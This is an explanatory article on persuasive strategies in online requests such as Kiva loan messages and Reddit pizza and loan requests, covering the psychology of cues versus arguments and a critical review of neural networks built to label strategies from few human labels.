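# Persuasive strategies in online requests, and the risks when language models use them

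## What is a persuasive strategy, and why would it work on a reader?

A persuasive strategy is a recognisable way of getting a reader to agree or act, such as stressing that time is short, giving exact figures, or describing a hardship so that the reader feels it. People use these strategies in requests, which are texts that ask readers to do something, such as lend, give or sign. Psychologists have run experiments on persuasion since the mid-twentieth century. In the 2010s, researchers in computing and linguistics began to study it in online requests, where strangers ask one another for loans and favours and the responses are recorded. Researchers now also study persuasion by language models, which are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and can write replies, as in a chatbot. Experiments reviewed in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon,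 2026) found that a conversation with a language model can shift people's political attitudes.

A short request from Kiva, a website where members of the public lend money without interest, gives an idea of what a strategy looks like on the page. In 2019 Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Let’s Make Your Request More Persuasive*, trained a neural network to label the strategy in each sentence of such requests. Here is a message on behalf of a juice seller named Rosa, partly in paraphrase, with the network's labels:

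- "5 days left $3475 needed": scarcity.
- We can do this! Rosa sells natural fruit juices: concreteness.
- What she earns covers the upkeep of her home and nothing more: concreteness.
- With a new loan she could buy enough stock to meet her customers' demand: impact.
- All this helps people improve their lives: impact.
- "Thank you kiva investors": other, meaning none of the strategies on the list.

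The content of this request is Rosa, her juice and a sum of money. The strategy is what the writer does with that content, and the same content can serve more than one strategy. In another example, Yang and colleagues count the statement that a borrower "is 51% raised and needs $825" as concreteness, but as scarcity when "in 3 days" is added. The labels are rough because the network assigns only one to each sentence. "We can do this!" contains no facts, but it gets the same label as the juice because the two are on the same line.

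A deadline of "5 days left" doesn't make Rosa a better borrower or her plan sounder, so it isn't obvious why it would persuade anyone.

### Arguments and cues

Yang and colleagues took their answer from the psychologist Shelly Chaiken. Chaiken (1980) argued in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* that people judge a message in one of two ways. In systematic processing, they work through the arguments to decide whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to an easily noticed cue, such as who is speaking or how the audience reacted. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) give "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness" as examples of these rules.

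Rules of thumb save effort at the price of more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to weigh arguments when being right matters to them and to follow cues when it doesn't. The later account by Chaiken and Ledgerwood turns this into a gap in confidence. A reader has some degree of confidence in a judgement and wants some degree of it. Cues come first because they are cheap. Only if they leave the reader less sure than she wants to be does she turn to the arguments, and then only if she has the time and knowledge to follow them. Cues should therefore beat arguments when the matter is unimportant to the reader, and also when she is hurried or ignorant of the subject. (A deadline of 35 minutes could thus work twice over, as a cue and as a reason not to think for long.)

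Chaiken's evidence for this was mixed. In her first experiment, 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as a switch to three terms a year. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likeability made no measurable difference. Students who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when the administrator was likeable, and the number of arguments made no measurable difference. This pattern fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that the two groups will differ from each other, and the statistical tests of that difference fell well short of significance.

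In the second experiment, eighty students in Toronto read either one argument from a likeable administrator or five from an unlikeable one. The new terms would start on one of two dates, four years apart, and the later date made them matter less to these students. With the later date, the likeable administrator's single argument moved opinion by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 2.18 for the unlikeable administrator's five. With the earlier date, the five arguments moved opinion slightly more, by 3.73 points to 2.78. The gap at the earlier date was not significant, but this time the reversal between the groups was.

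Richard Petty and John Cacioppo were developing a similar theory at the same time, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments that bear on the issue. A person who does a lot of it takes what they called the central route to a changed attitude, and a person who does little takes the peripheral route, which relies on cues. The route depends on how motivated and able the person is to think, so the model predicts much the same as Chaiken's about when cues will outweigh arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) objected to her test in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, because the number of arguments can itself work as a cue. A reader who weighs none of them can still see that there are six. The objection is a good one, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood themselves list "argument length equals argument strength" among the rules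 of thumb.

So Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They played 145 students a recorded proposal that all final-year students should sit a comprehensive exam, starting either the next year or in ten years. The proposal came either from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. When the exam was a year away, the source hardly mattered. Strong arguments produced mean attitude scores of 0.64 from the commission and 0.61 from the school class (in standard deviations from the overall average), while weak arguments produced −0.38 and −0.58. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered more. The commission scored 0.40 with strong arguments and 0.25 with weak ones, and the school class scored −0.12 and −0.64. This is the cleaner of the two experimental designs, and it supports both theories.

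The theories disagree on whether the two kinds of processing can happen at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that they can, and that cues can even affect how a person reads the arguments. In their view, the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. They describe an experiment with a made-up answering machine, in which some participants had good reason to judge it carefully. When the description mixed strong and weak points, these participants thought better of the same points if the text supposedly came from *Consumer Reports* than if it came from a shop's leaflet. The disagreement has since narrowed. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, present the elaboration likelihood model as a continuum from little thinking to much, along which the same factor can influence people in different ways. When readers think little, a pleasant feeling transfers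 directly to whatever they are considering. When they think more, they may examine the feeling as evidence, or it may bias their thoughts without their noticing.

The same strategy in a request can therefore act as a cue for one reader and an argument for another. "I'm desperate" may persuade one reader by arousing sympathy and another by giving information about how badly the writer needs the money.

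The main caution is that the effect may be small. Replications have tested a closely related prediction to the 1981 result, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Many Labs 3, which covered 2,365 people, found that strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones but found no reliable sign that the difference was larger among people who enjoy thinking, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) used a revised procedure with 1,219 people in nine places and did find the effect, though it was much smaller than in the study being repeated. The predicted effect is therefore probably real but easy to overrate. *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (Kerr, Schultz and colleagues) also used a replication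 to question whether the elaboration likelihood model still fits online advertising.

As a rough guide, the theories make sensible predictions about Rosa's readers. Somebody who skims a message about a stranger's juice business has little at stake, so the deadline or a friendly tone may be enough to persuade them. Somebody who lends at interest and could lose the money has more reason to look for proof. But the experiments measured what students thought about exams and term dates, and the students didn't have to give anything up.

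### The strategies themselves

Chaiken, Petty and Cacioppo explain when cues work, but not which cues a writer might use. To identify those, researchers mostly turn to the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who summarised his research for managers in Harvard Business Review's *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (2001). His six principles are reciprocity (people return favours), scarcity (they want what is running out), authority (they defer to experts), commitment and consistency (they stand by earlier choices), liking (they agree with people they like) and consensus (they do what others do). He later added a seventh, unity (people are influenced by members of their own group), according to a Paychex interview with him (2021).

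A much older division, from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, separates persuasion through the speaker's character (ethos), the audience's emotions (pathos), and reasoning (logos). Researchers still use it in computational work, though it is too coarse for sorting sentences. Yang and colleagues match logos to concrete facts, while Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, match it to statements about what a loan will achieve.

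The strategies listed below come from these two studies. In 2019, Yang and colleagues used six strategies, for Kiva alone. Chen and Yang used eight because they wanted a list that would apply to different kinds of request. Five strategies appear in both lists.

| Strategy | What the writer does | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Points to their own decision to act, and so vouches for it | "I loaned to her already." | 2019, 2021 |
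| Emotion | Uses strong feeling to make readers care | "Guys I'm desperate." | 2019, 2021 |
| Social identity | Appeals to a group that writer and reader share | "For those of you in our team who love bread" | 2019 |
| Concreteness, or evidence | Gives specific facts | "My insurance was canceled today." | 2019, 2021 |
| Impact | Describes what the help will achieve | "I will use this loan to pay my rent." | 2019, 2021 |
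| Scarcity | Stresses that time is short or the need urgent | "This loan is going to expire in 35 mins" | 2019, 2021 |
| Politeness | Thanks readers or asks courteously | "Your help is deeply appreciated!" | 2021 |
| Reciprocity | Offers something in return, to the giver or to others later | "I'll pay it forward with my first check." | 2021 |
| Credibility | Gives grounds for trust | "She has already repaid 2 previous loans." | 2021 |

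The boundaries between strategies are not always clear. Cialdini uses scarcity to mean that something is running out, which on Kiva is the time left to fund a loan. Chen and Yang also count as scarcity a pizza request from someone who hadn't eaten for two days, which is closer to plain need. They class credibility, together with evidence and impact, as something readers have to evaluate on its merits, whereas Chaiken and Petty treated a credible source as the standard example of a cue. Both can be right, because some signs of credibility, such as a professor's title, are cues, while others, such as two repaid loans, are decent evidence that a third will be repaid.

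None of the nine strategies is dishonest in itself. "This loan expires in 35 minutes" is useful information if it is true and a trick if it isn't. Simon separates persuasion from manipulation similarly. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A broader definition of manipulation also includes influence that bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, so even pressing a true deadline on a tired reader might count as manipulation.

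### Kiva, free pizza and r/Borrow

Both studies needed requests with recorded results. The Kiva requests came from lending teams, which members set up around a common interest, a school or a place. Each team has a discussion board, where a member who wants a particular borrower to get funded can post a message with a link to the loan. The writer is typically a fellow lender asking on someone else's behalf. Yang and colleagues scored each message by how many team members went on to lend to that borrower, using a logarithmic scale, so going from one lender to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

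The other two sites are forums on Reddit, a discussion website, where people ask on their own behalf. On Random Acts of Pizza, they ask strangers to buy them a pizza, and 30.1% of the requesters in Chen and Yang's collection got one. On r/Borrow, they ask for a loan and offer to pay interest, and 48.5% received the money. The outcome on both forums is yes or no. The three collections together contain more than 108,000 posts.

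Which strategies appear depends partly on who is asking and for what. Chen and Yang found commitment too rare on either Reddit forum to keep as a separate label, presumably because someone requesting a pizza can't say he has already contributed towards it. Reciprocity rarely appeared on Kiva, where the member who posts about Rosa's loan won't be the one who repays it.

All three are attractive to researchers because the outcome is an act. Someone lent money or bought a pizza, which is better evidence of persuasion than a mark on a 15-point scale. But researchers don't control the requests. Chaiken could decide who read six arguments and who read two, while people on Kiva and Reddit write what they like, so a strategy that often goes with success may not have caused it. Each outcome is also a response to the whole request. If a dozen team members lend to Rosa, researchers can count the lenders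 but can't tell whether the deadline, the juice or the thanks persuaded them.

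## How can a neural network learn to recognise strategies from few labels?

To study which strategies go with success, researchers need to know which strategy each sentence uses, and somebody has to read the sentence to decide. Yang and colleagues had 41,666 messages from Kiva's team boards. Chen and Yang later counted more than 140,000 sentences in a Kiva collection of about that size, so having two people label each sentence would take over 280,000 judgements. Nobody has to label the number of lenders, because Kiva records it for every message.

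Yang and colleagues paid people to label the sentences of only 1,200 messages, then trained a neural network on those labels and on the number of lenders each remaining message attracted. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training changes these values step by step to bring the function's outputs closer to known answers. Training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning. Unlabelled examples usually come with no answers, but here each one comes with the number of people who lent. A training signal that comes from the outcome of a whole text is called document-level supervision.

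In *Language Understanding in Social Context*, a lecture on this work, Yang gives the example of a message asking people to lend to a duck farm in Burma. Its writer mentions being the first to lend and says that the farm's owner will be able to support her children's education. The message persuaded 3 out of 50 people to lend. The network gets the text and the number of people it persuaded, and from many such pairs it has to learn to tell commitment from impact better.

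The idea came from computer vision, where networks learn to locate an object in a picture from a label for the whole picture. Its use on text wasn't quite new, although Yang and colleagues believed it was. Täckström and McDonald (2011), in *Semi-supervised latent variable models for sentence-level sentiment analysis*, had already combined many review ratings with a few sentence labels to learn whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (2017) did this without sentence labels.

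Sentiment is an easier case, though, because a review's rating and a sentence's sentiment are the same sort of thing, and a one-star review probably consists mostly of negative sentences. A lender count doesn't indicate whether a sentence uses commitment or emotion. From lender counts alone, a network might learn to sort sentences into seven groups that help to predict lending, but nobody could say in advance which group was scarcity, or whether any of them was. The labelled sentences link each group to a named strategy.

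### From words to a strategy

The design adapts an earlier network, which *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced for classifying reviews and other documents. Both networks work on two levels, combining words into sentences and then sentences into a document.

In the 2019 network, each word starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers, in this case 128. The numbers are random at first and change during training. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then goes through the sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which is another vector, of 256 numbers. At word j it computes

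hⱼ = (1 − zⱼ) hⱼ₋₁ + zⱼ nⱼ

where hⱼ₋₁ is the summary before this word, nⱼ is a proposed new summary that takes the word into account, and zⱼ sets the mix between them. If zⱼ is 0.1, the summary stays nine-tenths as it was. (In fact zⱼ is a vector too, so every number in the summary has its own mix.) The mix depends on the word's vector xⱼ and on the summary so far:

zⱼ = σ(W xⱼ + U hⱼ₋₁ + b)

Training adjusts the values W, U and b, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A similar formula controls how much of the old summary goes into the proposal nⱼ. Training can therefore produce a unit that barely changes its summary at a word like "is" but changes it sharply at "expire".

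The summary after the last word contains something of the whole sentence, but traces of the early words may have faded. The most developed version of the network deals with this by attention, which gives each word a weight:

uⱼ = tanh(W hⱼ + b)

αⱼ = exp(uⱼ · q) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · q)

s = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

The vector q is a learned template for an informative word, and the product uⱼ · q measures how well word j matches it. Taking exponentials makes these scores positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. The resulting attention weight αⱼ is word j's share of the sentence vector s, which summarises the sentence.

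A final formula turns the sentence vector into strategies:

p = softmax(V s + b)

V and b are again adjustable. They produce seven scores, one for each of the six strategies and one for "other", and softmax converts the scores to probabilities by the same exponentials and division. The network labels the sentence with the strategy that has the highest probability.

### From strategies to lenders

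A second GRU goes through the message one sentence at a time, and a second set of attention weights combines its summaries into a document vector v:

hᵢ = GRU(pᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

ỹ = W v + b

Here ỹ is the predicted natural logarithm of the number of lenders. It was 2.56, or about 13 lenders, for the message about Rosa's juice business, and 1.75, or about 6 lenders, for a message about a caterer who had one day left to raise $775.

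In the 2016 network of Yang and colleagues, this second GRU receives the whole sentence vector s, but in the 2019 network it receives only p, the seven probabilities. This restriction lets lender counts affect the strategy labels. If the prediction of lenders is wrong, training has to correct it partly by changing the probabilities, because the GRU receives nothing else about the sentence. If it received s, the network could predict lending from the borrower's trade or country and leave the strategies unchanged.

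But the seven numbers may stop describing strategies during training. If lenders prefer women's groups, for example, training could reduce the error by giving sentences about those groups a high probability of "concreteness", whether or not they contain concrete facts, as long as the rest of the network predicts more lenders when "concreteness" is high. Only the labelled sentences counteract this.

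### The loss function and its misprint

Training needs a single number to make smaller, which is the loss. In its working form, the loss for a batch of messages is

L = γA + βB + (1 − γ)C

- A is the sum of (y − ỹ)² over the messages with sentence labels, where y is the logarithm of the real number of lenders.
- B is the sum of −log p over the labelled sentences, where p is the probability that the network gave to the human label. This is the cross-entropy. It is near 0 when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.
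- C is the sum of (y − ỹ)² over the messages without sentence labels.

The weight γ is the share of messages in the batch that have sentence labels. Yang and colleagues set β to 10 after trying five values between 5 and 100.

The paper's formula has −βB where it should have +βB. B is already a sum of negative logarithms, so the extra minus would reward the network for giving the human label a low probability, and the loss would have no lower limit. This must be a misprint, since a network trained that way couldn't have reached the accuracy that the paper reports. The 2016 network and Chen and Yang's later model also minimise the negative logarithm.

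### A two-sentence example

The message "Two days left. Amina sells bread." can serve as an example, with invented numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses three labels instead of seven and assumes that the second GRU passes the probabilities on unchanged.

Suppose the first sentence gets scores of 1.95 for scarcity, 0.69 for concreteness and 0 for other. Their exponentials are 7.03, 1.99 and 1, which add to 10.02. Dividing each one by that total gives the probabilities in the top row of the table. The second sentence goes through the same steps. Attention gives the two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which produce the document vector in the bottom row.

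| | Scarcity | Concreteness | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two days left." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "Amina sells bread." | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Document vector | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

If the last layer multiplies these three numbers by 1, 2 and 0, the prediction is 0.50 + 0.72 = 1.22, or about 3.4 lenders. If five people actually lent, y is 1.61, the error is 0.39, and the squared error is 0.15. If a quarter of the messages in the batch have sentence labels, γ is 0.25.

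Without sentence labels, this message adds 0.75 × 0.15, or about 0.11, to the loss.

With sentence labels, the lender part is 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04. The raters chose scarcity for "Two days left" and concreteness for "Amina sells bread", so the cross-entropy is −log 0.70 − log 0.60 = 0.357 + 0.511 = 0.868. Multiplying this by 10 and adding the lender part gives a loss of about 8.7. Under the misprinted formula, the loss would be about −8.6. If the probability of scarcity in the first sentence then fell from 0.70 to 0.10, the loss would drop to about −28, which counts as an improvement.

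The prediction of 3.4 lenders was too low, and concreteness has more weight than scarcity in the last layer. Training can therefore raise the prediction by shifting some of the probability for "Two days left" from scarcity to concreteness, which would make the label less accurate. A shift of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03 if the message has no sentence labels. If it has them, the same shift lowers the lender part of the loss by only 0.01 and raises the cross-entropy part by 1.5. The shift therefore greatly increases the total loss on a labelled message, but the training set has 38 unlabelled messages for every labelled one.

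A single unlabelled message can thus push the network in the wrong direction, so the method relies on patterns across many messages. For example, the labelled sentences may have established "expire" and "days left" as signs of scarcity, and messages with such sentences may tend to attract few lenders. If "ends tonight" appears in no labelled sentence but in many unlabelled messages that attracted few lenders, giving it a high probability of scarcity reduces the error. The network then learns a new expression for a deadline without anyone labelling it. This works to the extent that different strategies are associated with different numbers of lenders, because the counts can't help to distinguish two strategies associated with the same number.

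### What the raters labelled

Yang and colleagues used only messages that contained a link to a loan. For labelling, they drew 200 messages of each length from one to six sentences. Messages of these lengths make up 89% of the collection. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each sentence. The workers had to be in the United States and to have had at least 98% of their earlier work approved.

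The raters' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.524, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean no more agreement than between unrelated ratings. Yang and colleagues call this moderate, but the guidelines they cite class values from 0.40 to 0.59 as fair. The measure was also designed for numerical ratings. Strategies have no order, so somebody must have converted the labels into numbers, perhaps as a yes or no for each strategy.

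The number of missing sentences is a simpler sign of the difficulty. Two hundred messages at each length from one to six sentences should contain 4,200 sentences in total. Yang and colleagues kept a sentence only if both workers had chosen the same label, which left 2,898, so the workers apparently disagreed on nearly a third.

Leaving those sentences out of training is defensible, since it isn't clear what the right answer would be, but leaving them out of the test is more of a problem. The network's accuracy was measured only on sentences whose strategy was obvious enough for two strangers to agree on it, and is probably lower for an ordinary Kiva sentence. Yang and colleagues then applied the network to the unlabelled messages to relate the strategies to success, and those messages presumably contain just as many doubtful sentences.

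The disputed sentences may also be missing from the text that the network received. The labelled messages average 2.4 sentences in the final data, though the sampling should have produced an average of 3.5. If they are missing, the network had to predict lending from incomplete messages, while the real lenders had seen the full ones.

The loss function could have accounted for disagreement between workers. When one worker labels a sentence as scarcity and the other as concreteness, the target can give each strategy a probability of one half. The cross-entropy is then the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the network assigns to the two strategies. The network would then learn that the sentence is ambiguous.

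Some disagreement was inevitable because each sentence could have only one strategy label. One sentence in the caterer message contains a deadline, a sum of money and the word "HELP" in capitals. The network labelled it scarcity, but a rater could reasonably have chosen concreteness. Chen and Yang later found that scarcity and evidence, their name for concreteness, had relatively similar representations in their model, and suggested that writers often use the two together.

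The network is a little less rigid than the labels, because it passes all seven probabilities to the second GRU. A sentence can be 0.5 scarcity and 0.4 concreteness. But those numbers could describe either a sentence that uses both strategies or one that uses a single strategy the network can't identify. The network could instead give each strategy its own probability, without making them add up to 1. A sentence with a deadline and a budget could then score 0.9 for both scarcity and concreteness. Raters would have to mark every strategy they saw, which is slower and gives them more to disagree about.

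### How well the labelling worked

Yang and colleagues divided the labelled sentences into 2,271 for training, 322 for choosing settings such as β, and 305 for the final test. They compared their network with simpler methods. One was a support vector machine, an older classification technique, which here used only the words in a sentence, not their order. Another was a GRU trained on the labelled sentences with no information about lending. In the table, the number of correct sentences is calculated from the accuracy, and the last column gives the typical error in the predicted logarithm of the number of lenders (the root mean squared error).

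| Method | Training signal | Accuracy | Correct out of 305 | Lending error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Sentence labels | 0.347 | 106 | – |
| GRU | Sentence labels | 0.518 | 158 | – |
| Hierarchical network | Sentence labels and lender counts, labelled messages only | 0.482 | 147 | 1.15 |
| The same, semi-supervised | As above, plus lender counts of 40,466 unlabelled messages | 0.561 | 171 | 1.05 |
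| With attention | As above | 0.569 | about 174 | 1.04 |
| With attention and context | As above, plus facts about team and loan | 0.552 | about 168 | 0.87 |

Random guessing among seven labels would be right about 14% of the time, so all of these methods learned something. A network that is wrong on more than two sentences in five may still be good enough for comparing averages over thousands of messages, if its mistakes aren't biased in one direction, but its label for any particular sentence isn't very reliable.

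Adding lender counts for the labelled messages alone did not help and may have hurt, as the hierarchical network labelled 11 fewer sentences correctly than the plain GRU. Adding the unlabelled messages improved the results. Yang and colleagues report a 16.4% improvement, but this is a relative gain over the hierarchical network, the weakest of their neural networks. The comparison with the GRU is more useful because it shows what somebody would gain by collecting lender counts at all. The semi-supervised network labelled 13 more sentences correctly than the GRU, or about 15 more with attention.

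A lead of 15 sentences is small, because on a test set of 305, an accuracy near 55% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, or 17 sentences. Since both networks labelled the same sentences, a more exact test would look only at those that one got right and the other got wrong. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were fewer than about 60 of these. Yang and colleagues tested each network against the one in the row above, so the significance marks in their table don't settle this. The test sentences also came from just 70 messages, and sentences from the same message are not independent evidence.

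The gain from attention is even harder to credit. Yang and colleagues mark it as significant, but it amounts to only two or three more sentences classified correctly. Even if the network with attention got every sentence right that the other network did, plus three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. They may have based the significance mark on something else, such as repeated training runs. A small gain would still be consistent with the 2016 network of Yang and colleagues, where attention added between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points over plain averaging on six collections of documents.

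Chen and Yang retested a slightly modified version of the network on Kiva messages, with new labels and a longer list of strategies. They measured macro F1, which combines missed labels and false alarms for each strategy and averages over the strategies, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. With only 20 labelled messages (81 sentences), the network scored 29.1, against 26.1 for a recurrent network trained on sentence labels alone. With 100 labelled messages the scores were 43.4 and 43.3, and with all 3,512 labelled sentences they were 54.8 and 54.6. Lender counts therefore helped when there were very few labels, but made almost no difference once there were a few hundred. In the 2019 study, the network still appeared to benefit with more than two thousand labelled sentences, scoring 51.8 against 47.9 for the GRU. The retest suggests that this gain may have been partly luck, though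 the two studies used different labels and slightly different networks.

Where the unlabelled messages help, it may be because they give the network far more practice with Kiva's vocabulary, rather than because lending reveals strategy. The word vectors started out random, and the labelled training sentences contain only about 39,000 words, so many words would occur only a few times. The unlabelled set adds forty thousand messages. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added more of these messages, which fits either explanation. One could tell the two apart by shuffling the lender counts among the messages before training. If accuracy stayed up, the counts would have contributed little.

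The results with context are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues gave the last layer some facts besides the text: the team's size, its past lending, the number of messages it had posted, the number of borrowers and the amount requested. These matter because the lender count ignores the size of the audience, so three lenders out of 50 and three out of 5,000 produce the same y. With the extra facts, the typical error in predicted lenders fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.4. (The paper gives the new error as 0.87 in one place and 0.84 in another.) The strategy labels did not improve. The network labelled about five fewer sentences correctly, which is too few to call a decline. The labels might have been expected to improve because the network no longer had to explain a big team's lending by the wording of its messages.

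The network did best on concreteness, social identity and scarcity. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because these strategies have characteristic words, and the words with the highest attention weights partly support this explanation. For scarcity they include "minutes", "expire", "hours" and "left", which fit the strategy. For social identity they include "team" and "members", but also "captain", "promotion" and "spirits", which look like the vocabulary of particular Kiva teams. For concreteness they include "women", "married", "year-old", "sells" and "business". These words occur in factual sentences, but they mostly describe who the borrower is and what she does. A network that relies on them may be recognising the content of a Kiva request as much as the writer's strategy, and it could easily miss concrete facts about a cancelled insurance policy or an empty fridge.

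## How did later models separate what a request says from how it persuades?

Because the 2019 network predicted lending from its strategy probabilities alone, its strategy labels could also encode facts about the borrower. To keep such facts separate, Chen and Yang's model represents each sentence with a strategy label y and a content vector z, where "content" means whatever the label leaves out.

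### Rebuilding sentences from content and strategy

The model is a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has one network, the encoder, that compresses an input into a short description, and another, the decoder, that is trained to rebuild the input from that description. In the variational kind, the encoder produces probabilities instead of one fixed description. For "Your help is deeply appreciated!", it might give politeness a probability of 0.9 and z a range of likely values. The model draws a y and a z from these probabilities, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the sentence.

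The model assumes that strategy and content are independent of each other and that the sentence s depends on both:

p(s, z, y) = p(s | z, y) p(z) p(y)

Training should make real sentences probable, but calculating p(s) exactly would mean averaging over every possible z and y. Chen and Yang therefore maximised a quantity that can never exceed log p(s), the evidence lower bound:

log p(s) ≥ E[log p(s | z, y)] − E[KL(q(z | s, y) ‖ p(z))] − KL(q(y | s) ‖ p(y))

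Here q is the encoder's probability distribution, and E is an average over samples from it. KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is 0 if they are the same.

- E[log p(s | z, y)] is high when the decoder rebuilds the sentence well.
- The KL for z is a penalty that grows as the encoder's z departs from a standard bell curve, so it limits how much information z can carry.
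- The KL for y is a penalty that grows as the strategy probabilities depart from the shares of the strategies in the training data.

The penalty on z encourages the separation. If y is already "politeness", words such as "thank" and "appreciated" become likely without any help from z, so the cheapest way to rebuild the sentence is to leave to y whatever y can express. As in 2019, the labelled sentences tie the values of y to named strategies. For these sentences, a cross-entropy term with a weight of 5 trains the encoder to predict the human label. (The printed formula multiplies the logarithms of a request's sentences where it should add them. With two sentences, the product would reward wrong labels.)

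Chen and Yang also used the outcomes, by adding a network that predicts a request's result from the y and z of all its sentences. Training can then correct a wrong prediction by changing z instead of the strategy probabilities. This makes the strategy labels less likely to drift towards facts about the borrower, but the model also learns less about strategy from the outcomes.

One technical obstacle remained. Training works out how a small change in each adjustable value would change the result, and a random draw in the middle blocks that calculation. For z there is a simple remedy, which is to write it as μ + σε, where ε is random noise and the encoder supplies μ and σ. A small change in μ then has a known effect on z. But a choice between labels has no small changes, because y is either scarcity or it isn't. The Gumbel softmax replaces the choice with a mixture:

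yₖ = exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The encoder gives strategy k the probability πₖ, and gₖ is noise from the Gumbel distribution. This noise gives strategy k the highest score with a probability of exactly πₖ, so the formula imitates a random draw. The lower the temperature τ, the closer the mixture comes to a single choice. Suppose the sentence "Two days left." has probabilities of 0.70 for scarcity, 0.20 for concreteness and 0.10 for other, and the noise is 0.1, 1.0 and −0.2. At τ = 1 the mixture is 0.55, 0.39 and 0.06. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.97, 0.03 and almost 0. Chen and Yang lowered τ gradually, so training began with smooth mixtures and ended with nearly definite labels.

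### What the separation gained

Four trained research assistants labelled the sentences. Their agreement on a shared set of 100 requests, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), averaged 0.54 for Kiva, 0.61 for Random Acts of Pizza and 0.62 for r/Borrow. The assistants then worked alone, so the test labels probably include a fair number that a colleague would have disputed.

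The table shows macro F1 for strategy labels after training on 20 labelled documents (59 to 99 sentences) and on all the labelled documents (1,382 to 3,512 sentences). An LSTM is a recurrent network similar to the GRU, and BERT is a language model already trained on large amounts of general text.

| Model | Kiva, 20 | Kiva, all | Pizza, 20 | Pizza, all | Borrow, 20 | Borrow, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
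| LSTM, sentence labels only | 26.1 | 54.6 | 28.5 | 47.8 | 53.4 | 74.4 |
| 2019 network, modified | 29.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 74.5 |
| BERT, sentence labels only | 28.6 | 57.0 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| Autoencoder without outcomes | 30.9 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 48.8 | 59.2 | 74.6 |
| Autoencoder with outcomes | 31.5 | 55.4 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 74.7 |
| Autoencoder with outcomes and BERT | 34.2 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 58.3 | 62.6 | 75.9 |

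On Kiva, the 2019 network's 3-point lead over the LSTM nearly disappears when all the labels are used. But Chen and Yang had changed the network so that its outcome predictor received z as well as y. This removed the restriction that had let lender counts influence the labels, so their retest is weaker evidence against the original network than it appears.

The autoencoder without outcomes did better than the modified network. With 20 documents, it beat the LSTM by 4.8 points on Kiva, 3.2 on pizza requests and 5.8 on r/Borrow. Adding the outcomes brought a further 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error. So when labels are scarce, unlabelled requests help mainly by giving the model more text to learn from, and knowing which ones succeeded adds little. On pizza requests, the full autoencoder raised BERT's score from 30.6 to 41.0. Chen and Yang didn't try BERT with an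 autoencoder that ignored outcomes, but the other results suggest that most of this gain also came from learning to rebuild sentences.

The gains with 20 documents depend on how the KL penalty on y is set. If the penalty is too strong, the encoder gives every sentence nearly the same strategy probabilities, so Chen and Yang applied it only above a threshold of 1.2. With the threshold at 0, macro F1 on Kiva fell from 31.5 to 22.8, below the plain LSTM, and the same happened on the other two sites. They tuned their settings on development sets of 200 to 400 labelled documents, so someone with only 20 would have to guess the right values.

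None of the models predicted outcomes well. The best version correctly predicted the outcome of 67.8% of the pizza requests, but 69.9% of all requesters got no pizza, so always guessing failure would have done about as well. The test set has only 300 requests, so its share of failures could easily be five points higher or lower. On r/Borrow, the best version got 57.5% right where always guessing failure would get about 51.5%, a small but probably real advantage. On Kiva, it had to predict whether a request attracted one, two, three, or four or more lenders, and was right 36.7% of the time. The shares that Chen and Yang give for these groups add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Always guessing one lender would have beaten the model if their figure of 44.1% for that group is correct, but would have done slightly worse if it should be 34.1%.

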